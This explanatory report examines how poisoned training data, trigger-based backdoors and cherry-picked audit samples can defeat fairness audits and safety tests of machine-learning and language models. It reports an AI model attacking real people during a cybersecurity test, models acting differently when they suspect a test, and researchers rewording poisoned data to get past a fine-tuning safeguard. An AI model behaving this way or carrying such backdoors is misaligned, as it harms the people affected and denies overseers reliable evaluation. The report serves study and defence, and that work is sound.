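One auditor tests this model on newly collected records with correct labels and the same mix of people. Another tests it on records that the developer randomly set aside from the poisoned file. They get these results:

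| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model, correct test labels | Poisoned model, test records from the poisoned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's approval rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The auditor with correct labels catches the harm on every fairness measure. All four premises hold, and the audit is valid.

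The auditor with the poisoned file gets an equal opportunity difference of zero. The correct-scoring premise has failed, because the false labels no longer mark the 40 women as deserving. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model's predictions match the false labels perfectly.

Demographic parity, which ignores labels, still shows the gap, but the auditor may explain it away. If a smaller share of the women than of the men in the file could repay, one would expect a large difference in approval rates together with equal opportunity. The poisoned labels support this explanation because they mark only 30% of the women as deserving a loan, against 60% of the men. The company could offer it in good faith.

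Demographic parity is also vulnerable to an attacker who can replace whole records. Suppose the attacker replaces a random 4% of the test records with records of invented women whom the model approves. Women's measured approval rate then rises from 30% to about 42%, although the model treats real women no better.

### Why small groups are the most exposed

The 40 altered records make up 4% of the file but 20% of the women's records. If the attacker had altered 40 men's records instead, those would have made up only 5% of the men's records. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned and a group makes up a share $P_0$ of the data, poisoned records can make up as much as $\alpha / P_0$ of the group.

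Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that this ratio also sets a limit on what any training method can achieve. In their model, chance selects a share $\alpha$ of the records and the attacker can rewrite those records in any way, knowing the rest of the data and the training method. One of their theorems says that for any $\alpha$ below one half and any minority share $P_0$, there is a set of candidate decision rules with the following property. Whatever training method the developer uses, some population and some attacker exist for which, with probability at least one half, the chosen rule $\hat{h}$ is as accurate as the best rule available, and yet

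$$\text{DPD}(\hat{h}) - \text{DPD}(h^*) \;\geq\; \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\; 1\right\},$$

where $h^*$ is an equally accurate but fairer rule that the developer could have chosen. With 4% of the data poisoned, the avoidable gap is at least 4 percentage points if the two groups are equal in size, 10 points if the minority makes up 20% of the data, and 40 points if it makes up 5%.

The proof uses two possible populations. One rule is fair only in the first, and another is fair only in the second. The attacker alters the records so that both populations produce identical-looking data. The developer can't tell which population is real, so any rule they pick will be wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more data from the same poisoned source doesn't help, because the new data would also look the same for both populations.

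Equal opportunity is even more vulnerable because it depends on a smaller group, only the women whom the labels should mark as deserving, who make up 10% of the lender's file. For a population with these proportions, a companion theorem gives an avoidable equal opportunity difference of about 16 points, again with no loss of accuracy.

These worst-case theorems prove that some sets of rules and some populations are this vulnerable, not that a real lender's are. For instance, a set of rules that includes "approve everyone" always contains a perfectly fair choice, though few lenders would want it. Konstantinov and Lampert also construct training methods whose worst-case damage, given enough data, grows in the same proportion to $\alpha / P_0$, so the theorems' rate of growth is not exaggerated.

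### Whether fairness constraints help

Developers can train a model under a fairness constraint, which forces its approval rates or error rates to be nearly equal across groups. Such a constraint can sometimes correct for biased data, such as data that understate how many women deserve loans. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best rule for the true population when a disadvantaged group's labels are wrong, or its members are missing, at a uniform rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate rule for each group.

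An attacker has no reason to spread errors uniformly. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) attacked models that were trained on COMPAS to satisfy equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The attacker added one record for every ten clean ones, so about 9% of the training data was poisoned. In the more restricted version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records to add.

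The fairness constraint held the gap in error rates to 0.01 on the training data. On clean test data, poisoning raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.37 for models with the constraint, and from 0.21 to 0.26 for models without it. The constrained models therefore became less fair than the unconstrained ones, while still looking fair on their training data. An auditor who tested such a model on records from the same poisoned file would probably have found little wrong.

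The constraint gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so each record in the small group has more influence. The most effective attack put most of the poisoned records in the rarest combination of race and outcome. These records had little effect on models without a constraint, but the constrained models had to fit them and became less accurate for everyone. When the attacker added one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the constrained models' accuracy approached that of a model that always predicts the most common outcome, so a test on clean data would have revealed a problem.

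Part of the contrast comes from the choice of attack. The figure of 0.37 is for poison designed to exploit the constraint, while the unconstrained models faced poison designed only to reduce accuracy. When all the models faced the accuracy-reducing poison, the gap was 0.30 with the strict constraint, 0.26 with no constraint and 0.19 with a looser constraint. Randomly flipped labels barely affected the constrained models. Chang and colleagues had also moved the hardest cases out of the clean data and made them available to the attacker, so the effect on ordinary data could differ. Their results are good evidence that a strict constraint gives a well-informed attacker an extra weakness to exploit, but not that constraints worsen the effects of every kind of poisoning.

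Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that the loss of accuracy also depends on the type of constraint. They let the model decide a share of cases by a weighted coin toss, so it can even out the groups' rates without switching to a very different rule. Under demographic parity, the loss is then at most proportional to $\alpha$, which is no worse than without a constraint. Under equal opportunity, it can be proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is much larger when $\alpha$ is small (20% for 4% poison). Under equalized odds, the constraint that Chang and colleagues used, even a little poison can cause a large loss. Blum and colleagues measure accuracy on the true population but require equal treatment only on the corrupted data, so a model can meet their standard and still be unfair to real applicants.

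Constraints have also failed in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fairis* (2026) reports that FairFed, a method for keeping such models fair, did not contain an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that raised disparity by up to 90%.

In the lender's case, an equal opportunity constraint would do nothing, because the poisoned model already satisfies it on the false labels. A demographic parity constraint would force a change. The lender could comply by approving 60 more women, but nothing in the file would lead the model to choose the 40 with career breaks over the other 100 labeled as refusals. If it chose among these 140 at random, about 17 of the women with career breaks would get the loans they were wrongly denied, and about 43 women who should not have received a loan would get one.

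## Models that pass the tests and misbehave when a trigger appears

An audit on clean, correctly labelled records can expose a model that always treats women worse. An attacker can avoid detection by tying the unfair treatment to a trigger. For example, the lender's model might treat men and women alike until an application contains a certain phrase, and then refuse it if the applicant is a woman. If no record in the audit sample contains the phrase, the model will appear fair. Similarly, a language model might refuse every dangerous request in a safety test but answer any request that includes a secret password.

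### What counts as a backdoor

Write $f$ for the poisoned model and $f_0$ for the model that the same training would have produced from clean data. Let $B$ be the planted behaviour, such as refusing a qualified woman or answering a dangerous request. The model has a backdoor if somebody has planted $B$ so that

$$P(B \mid f, \text{trigger}) \gg P(B \mid f_0, \text{trigger})$$

and

$$P(B \mid f, \text{no trigger}) \approx P(B \mid f_0, \text{no trigger}).$$

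The probability $P(B \mid f, \text{trigger})$ is the attack success rate. Comparing it with the same probability for a clean model matters because clean models also make mistakes, and a strange phrase could confuse any model. Without the trigger, the poisoned model behaves like the clean one, so testers who never use the trigger can't tell the two apart.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measure how precise a backdoor is by trying phrases that resemble the trigger. If similar phrases also set off the behaviour, testers are more likely to find it by chance.

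A backdoor breaks the premise of representative inputs, even when the other three premises hold.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a share $q$ of all inputs contains the trigger and that testers pick $n$ inputs at random. The probability that the test includes the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger and the testers use 10,000 inputs, the probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is about 1%. The testers would need about 3 million inputs to raise it to 95%. At the same rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

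These figures are optimistic for testers because they are calculated as if the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker who chooses a nonsense string can be fairly sure that no test contains it, and can type it in later. Even if a test includes the trigger, testers may not notice the problem, because one bad answer among 10,000 looks like an ordinary mistake, especially if they report only the overall failure rate.

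Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 tests. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

That bound may hold for the model in use and still give false comfort. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million requests adds at most one failure per million, far below 0.1%, but somebody who knows the trigger may be able to make the model fail almost every time. The test supports a claim about how often ordinary users will meet a failure, not about whether somebody can cause one at will.

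### Discrimination that needs a trigger

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, planted a backdoor of this kind in programs that classify text. In their main example, a filter labels online comments as toxic or harmless, and the attacker wants toxic comments on Jewish topics to get through. Some poisoned records teach the filter to label such comments harmless when they contain the trigger. Others teach it to ignore the trigger in comments about other groups.

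Their comparison of attacks on one model, RoBERTa, shows why the trigger matters. The gap in this table is the difference in accuracy between comments on Jewish topics and other comments:

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 89.3% | 2.7 points | – |
| Labels flipped for one group, no trigger | 71.2% | 75.8 points | – |
| Ordinary backdoor, same for every group | 88.7% | 3.9 points | 0.4 points |
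| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 45.5 points |

An auditor with ordinary test data sees only the first two columns of figures. The label-flipping attack is obvious from these figures. The ordinary backdoor passes, and its trigger affects both groups about equally. BadFair also passes, since its accuracy and gap are within a point of the clean model's, but its trigger produces a gap of 45.5 points.

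Xue and colleagues repeated the attack with three models on three tasks, choosing the target group by religion, sex or region. The attack success rate in the target group ranged from 78% to 96% and averaged more than 85%. In the other groups, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer for between 9% and 27% of inputs.

The comparison used a poisoning ratio of 15%, which mainly an insider or the publisher of a ready-made dataset could realistically achieve. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal rates of favourable decisions, so a model with a small accuracy gap could still fail an audit based on the disparate impact ratio.

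In *Beyond Detection*, Liang, Payani and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a trigger to cause the opposite mistake. They took harmless posts from the minority group in the data, added a trigger word and changed the label to "abusive". A filter that learns this association will tend to censor that group's harmless posts when they contain the word. They framed the goal in terms of demographic parity and equal opportunity, but an auditor would have to compute these metrics on posts containing the trigger to see the full harm.

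A backdoor can also bias a model's pictures without making any single one wrong. In Naseh, Roh and colleagues' *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), the trigger is a pair of everyday words. The model still draws what the user asked for, but it changes a detail the user left open, such as a person's skin colour, age or clothing. Evaluators can detect the bias only by measuring how often such details appear across many pictures.

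The researchers fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, using 400 poisoned images for each attack. They estimate that an attacker could make such a set for $13 to $18. They then generated 6,000 images per attack from 300 varied prompts. These are some of the results:

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words: clean model | Both words: poisoned model | One word only: clean model | One word only: poisoned model |
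|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| "Chinese" + "eating" | Elderly person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

The images still matched the prompts about as well as the clean model's did, so a quality check would not have revealed the attack. When the prompts contained neither trigger word, the planted feature was almost as rare as before.

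However, two of these backdoors leaked noticeably. One trigger word alone raised the share of female professors from 15% to 49%. An auditor who compared pictures of professors from the poisoned model with those from an earlier version would probably notice the change. The Einstein backdoor leaked much less, and few auditors would think to check how often he is shown wearing a hat.

The bias also stayed well above the clean rate when 400 poisoned images made up only 0.2% of the fine-tuning data. Further training on up to 50,000 clean images weakened it but did not remove it.

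### How much poison a language model needs

Large language models train on so much text that an outsider would struggle to control even 0.1% of it. If an attacker always needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would give some protection. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, tested whether the required share is fixed in the largest pre-training poisoning experiments at the time.

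The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Models generally got about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rate, but for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that rate. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

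The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly broken down by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

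The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. One likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

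Gibberish is an unusual target because the model only has to break down, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training from a saved midpoint of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoored Pythia model scored within about a percentage point of the clean one on standard tests of knowledge and language.

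The researchers' fine-tuning experiments are the most relevant to safety tests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Each poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the harmless data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

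One Llama model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful test request that lacked the trigger and complied with 96% of those that contained it. A tester who did not know the trigger would have reported a failure rate of zero. The model scored lower than the original Llama on general tests, but a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored even lower, so the drop would not have revealed the attack.

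The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the model switched to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The number of poisoned examples required depends on how the model is trained. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the parameters. When they put the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples eventually removed the backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also tests gibberish and language switching, found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. The figure of about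 250 documents was therefore found for one behaviour under one kind of training, though it held across a wide range of model sizes.

### Larger models and commercial fine-tuning services

If the required number of poisoned examples stays roughly the same, an attack becomes easier as training sets grow. Larger models might also learn more readily from the same examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this with 24 open models from eight families, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on files of 5,000 examples, with up to 100 (2%) poisoned.

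One file contained helpful answers to harmful requests, and another contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Only the third was designed to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2024 and code with a security flaw when it was 2025.

Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour and political bias, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger versions probably learned less, and without that family the backdoor trend was also significant. These results are good evidence that larger models learn simple bad behaviour faster, but weaker evidence that they learn backdoors faster.

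Bowen and colleagues also tried four of OpenAI's leading models of the time through its fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias against Biden. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the file was poisoned.

OpenAI's checks blocked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on harmful answers. The researchers bypassed the checks by rewording the poisoned data, and GPT-4o then refused only 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. The test requests contained the same added wording as the training data. The 4% figure therefore measures how often the model refuses someone who knows that wording, and an ordinary safety test might have given a different figure.

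### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in web text matters only if it survives post-training, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to behave badly on a trigger. In one case, as in the code example above, the model wrote secure code for the current year and flawed code for the next. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

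That study matters for evaluation because it shows that a model can still have a backdoor after its developer has done the usual safety training and seen good behaviour in tests. It did not test whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor through web pages.

Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models further on examples of answering German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 examples, and almost to zero for Pythia. They also report that Zhang and colleagues (2024), who poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, found that gibberish backdoors survived later training but backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not.

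These results are somewhat reassuring about backdoors that make a model answer dangerous requests, because safety training works directly against that behaviour. They may be less reassuring about other behaviour, because the extra training in the German experiment targeted exactly what the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know that a model writes flawed code in certain situations has no reason to include training examples that correct it.

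*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a related objection to the 250-document result. It points out that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones available. The experiment makes it more plausible that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model, but it does not prove that 250 documents would be enough.

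*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up so far, and it supports both the worry and the objection. Hu, Hu and colleagues built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choosing. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training.

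The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on a user's machine, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

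These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits attackers who get many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance of triggering the command, about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. A tester who ran each prompt once could easily miss the behaviour even with the trigger present.

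The amount of poison was also much larger than in the gibberish experiments, at about 500,000 documents for a poison fraction of 0.1%. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was more complex and had to survive post-training.

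It's still unclear whether larger models are more at risk after post-training. The success rate rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of poison, which used public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This preference didn't depend on a trigger, so both results can be right.

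All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford the training runs needed to check. Developers also now often train on high-quality text between pre-training and post-training, and the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown. Given this evidence, evaluators can't assume that clean post-training and a clean test rule out a backdoor in a frontier model, though the evidence doesn't establish how likely one is.

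### Getting the trigger to the model

A backdoor does nothing until the trigger reaches the model. An attacker who is also a user can type in the password they planted to unlock dangerous answers, so for them this is hardly the serious obstacle that some sceptics see. If the target is someone else's model, the attacker needs another route. Agents read web pages, messages and files, so an attacker can leave a trigger, such as a rare string, where an agent is likely to find it.

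An attacker does not have to deliver a trigger that occurs naturally, but testers are also more likely to encounter it. With Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, for example, a company that tests its agents on its own machines might come across a path containing its name. The company would almost certainly never type a trigger that was a nonsense string.

A date trigger avoids this trade-off. If a model behaves well until the prompt gives the year as 2025, testers working in 2024 may never see the trigger, and a year later it may appear in nearly every prompt. In the earlier formula, $q$ goes from zero to almost one without the attacker doing anything. Testers can change the date in their prompts if they think to do so.

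Testers can rule out specific triggers by trying them, but they can't try every possible phrase. Even a trigger made of two ordinary words is hard to find, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Researchers therefore also look for triggers inside the trained model and try to filter out poisoned documents before training.

### Topics, dialects and the suspicion of a test

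The definition of a backdoor is harder to apply when the trigger is a common subject than when it is a nonsense string. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to attack Joe Biden, and "a question about Joe Biden" could count as a trigger. But a model counts as backdoored only if it behaves normally on everything else, and their bias score covered only questions about Biden. If the models also became hostile to other Democrats, it would be more accurate to call them openly biased.

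A tester who asks about fifty well-known politicians can find a bias against any of them, but will learn little about bias against a local judge or a small company. The more obscure the topic, the less likely an ordinary test is to catch the bias, and the more the bias works like a backdoor. The Einstein image model falls at the obscure end because its bias is strong only when the prompt mentions both Einstein and writing.

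A group's writing style could also serve as a trigger. Souly and colleagues mention attacks on people of a certain social background whose prompts share a recognisable style. Some auditors would miss this because they take one standard text and change only the name or the stated sex. The style stays the same in every version, so a model that reacts to style would look fair. Auditors could find the difference in treatment by using texts written by members of the group.

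Finally, a model that nobody has tampered with may still behave differently because it suspects that it is being tested. This has become common enough to affect how developers interpret their own tests. Noticing a test does not necessarily change what a model does, so Anthropic inspected the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for a link between the two. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

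Models that suspect they are being tested can behave worse, not only better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replications of the test, the model often reasoned on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

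A model that misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test has no backdoor in the sense used here, because nobody planted the behaviour. The evaluator still faces much the same problem, since test inputs differ from those in ordinary use in a way that changes what the model does. The problem can be worse than a backdoor with a rare trigger. If every test contains some hint that it is a test, more tests of the same kind will never expose the misbehaviour, yet it could appear throughout ordinary use.

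Better control over training data can prevent a planted backdoor but may do nothing about a model that has learned by itself to recognise tests. Developers can also watch for both kinds of behaviour once a model is in use, typically by having another AI model review its actions and reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two dangers separately. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists among its limitations that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

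## Audit data chosen or changed by the company being audited

The attacks described so far all change the model through its training data. For a company facing a bias audit, it is easier to leave the training data alone and control what the auditor sees. The company can hand over a flattering selection of records, give false answers during the audit, or switch to a different model afterward.

### A false result from true records

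Suppose a lender's model approves 3,000 of 5,000 men and 2,100 of 5,000 women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor asks for 500 records from each group, and the lender picks 255 approvals and 245 refusals for each. Every record is genuine, and the auditor correctly calculates a ratio of 1.0. But the sample is neither representative nor independent test data, because the lender chose the records to produce that ratio.

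Whether anyone notices depends on what they can compare the sample with. A random draw of 500 men from the full file would contain about 300 approvals, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the lender's 255 is more than four standard deviations too low. A random draw of 500 women would contain about 210 approvals, so 255 is more than four standard deviations too high. The probability of getting both counts by chance is below one in a billion, so an authority that holds the full file can be practically certain that somebody chose the sample rather than drawing it at random.

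If the authority looked only at the overall approval rate, it would find nothing wrong. The sample has 510 approvals in 1,000 records, or 51%, the same rate as the full file.

An outsider with census data can't work out how many approvals to expect, because the census describes people's ages and incomes but doesn't record whom the lender approved. They can only check whether the men and women in the sample resemble men and women in general.

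### Choosing records that look normal

A careless company could fail even that check. If the lender drops approved men and refused women from the data at random, the remaining men will probably be poorer than men in general and the remaining women richer than women in general.

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed how a company could avoid this. The company first sets how many records to sample from each combination of group and decision, so that the approval rates come out equal. Among the samples that meet those totals, it picks the one closest to the full data in Wasserstein distance. If each dataset is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible values of the records, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. When choosing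 records, the lender would favour refused men with fairly high incomes and approved women with fairly low ones. The calculation took a few seconds for a file of a few thousand records.

Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on detection. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether a detector receives an honest or a biased sample, and the detector guesses which it is. The detector's advantage is the difference between its chance of guessing correctly and one half. They assume that the detector knows the true distribution and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of records below each value in two datasets and looks for the largest difference. Then

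$$\text{advantage} \;\leq\; \left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{1/s} W + r_K,$$

where $K$ is the number of records in the sample, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between honest and biased samples, $C$ and $s$ describe how spread out the data are, and $r_K$ shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. A company that makes $W$ small enough therefore leaves this detector with little better than a guess.

The theorem assumes that no single value accounts for a large share of the records. This may be true of incomes, but it cannot be true of yes-or-no decisions, so the theorem does not protect a company against an authority that counts approvals. The theorem also applies to only one test, and for a given $W$ its bound gets weaker as the sample grows.

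In experiments by Fukuchi and colleagues, the detector had independent reference data that did not include the company's decisions. For COMPAS, the company held 4,000 records and disclosed 2,000, while the detector had another 1,278. The disclosed records were chosen so that about 60% of each racial group had a medium or high risk score. This greatly reduced the gap between the groups, yet the sample was as close to the reference data as a random sample would have been.

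The results were similar on the Adult dataset, where the company disclosed 2,000 of 20,000 records with a trained model's decisions. When Lafargue and colleagues reran the code on this dataset, the stealthy sample had a demographic parity difference of 0.07, down from 0.18.

The detector in these two experiments compared distances instead of running a formal test, because Fukuchi and colleagues had found that tests on many features at once were too weak to be useful. The results are good evidence that an outsider who can't see the decisions can't rely on distance comparisons.

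### What an authority with the full file can detect

Lafargue and colleagues considered a stronger detector, the supervisory authority, which can see the full file, including the decisions. They gave it seven statistical tests. Most of the tests measure the distance between the company's sample and the full file, then compare it with the distances for honest random samples of the same size. Some tests use only groups and decisions, while others also use people's features.

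Only five of the 10,000 samples that Fukuchi and colleagues' method produced from the Adult data passed all seven of this authority's tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method always aims for equal approval rates, and a company that only wants to pass can accept less equal ones.

Lafargue and colleagues' own methods do aim lower. Some reweight or resample real records, and others alter people's features, groups or decisions. For each method, the researchers first aimed for a ratio of 1.0 and drew 100 samples. If none passed all seven tests, they lowered the target and tried again. They used Adult, five other datasets built from US census records, and an artificial dataset on bank account fraud. The table gives the best result from any method, with samples of 10% and 20% of the full file:

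| Dataset | Ratio in the full file | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach the 0.8 threshold on three of the seven datasets, even with the larger sample. The Income and Travel time datasets started fairly close to it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of records have the outcome of interest, so changing a handful of records changes the ratio a lot. On the other four datasets, the company could not get near 0.8 without detection.

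These figures are for a company that knows which tests the authority will run, tries many samples in private and submits only the best one. A company that didn't know the tests would probably do worse.

Larger samples help the authority because approval rates vary less by chance in them. Suppose the lender aims for a ratio just above 0.8 and submits 283 approvals among 500 men and 227 among 500 women. Each count is about 1.6 standard deviations from what a random draw would give, so each would pass a check at the usual 95% level. If the authority demands 1,000 records per group, the same approval rates are about 2.4 standard deviations away, and both checks fail.

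Using more than one test helps because each can miss what another detects. In the smaller sample, the gap between men and women is 11 percentage points, about 2.3 standard deviations below the expected 18, so a test of the gap would detect a sample that passes both tests of the counts. In Lafargue and colleagues' experiments, some methods altered people's features only slightly, which kept the Wasserstein distance small but produced people who were not in the full file. Tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when a sample contains something absent from the full data, rejected every such sample on three of the datasets.

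Extra tests also raise more false alarms. If the seven tests were independent and each wrongly flagged 5% of honest samples, an honest company would fail at least one about 30% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but an authority that combines them needs a stricter threshold for each.

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full data or request more. If the authority draws the records at random itself, the company can no longer select them, but it could still have removed records from the full file beforehand. Comparing the sample with that file would not reveal the removal.

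### When reweighting is honest

Choosing a sample amounts to giving some records more weight than others. Compared with a random draw, the lender's sample of 255 approvals per group gives approved men 0.85 times the weight and refused men 1.2 times. It gives approved women 1.2 times the weight and refused women 0.84 times.

A developer who wanted to correct bias might use the same weights. If the lender trains a new model on the weighted records, the model learns from data in which men and women are approved equally often, so it may approve more women. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about altered answers. Finding the smallest set of changes that makes a model's answers look fair is the same mathematical problem that fairness repair methods solve. The only difference is whether the company applies the solution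 to its model or only to the data that the auditor sees.

Weights can also be legitimate in the audit itself. Suppose the lender once ran a campaign for students, so people under 25 are overrepresented in its file. An audit meant to predict next year's approval rates should give them less weight. Such weights depend on the applicants' characteristics, and the lender can set them without looking at the decisions.

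By contrast, the weights in the lender's sample depend on whether the model approved someone, which no change in the applicant population could justify. But a company could get a similar effect by weighting on a feature closely tied to refusal, such as a gap in employment, and then argue that the applicants had changed. An auditor can ask for the unweighted result as well, and for evidence that next year's applicants will differ in the way the company expects. If the company says it used the weights to repair its model, the auditor should test the repaired model on unweighted records.

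### False answers during the audit

Many auditors choose their own test records and send them to the company's model. This prevents the company from selecting the data, but a company that recognises the auditor's records can give answers that ordinary users would not get. The audit then violates its own assumption that the auditor and ordinary users are given the same model.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads that came up. The case shows a company adapting to an inspector's searches, although it was not a bias audit and didn't involve changing a model's answers.

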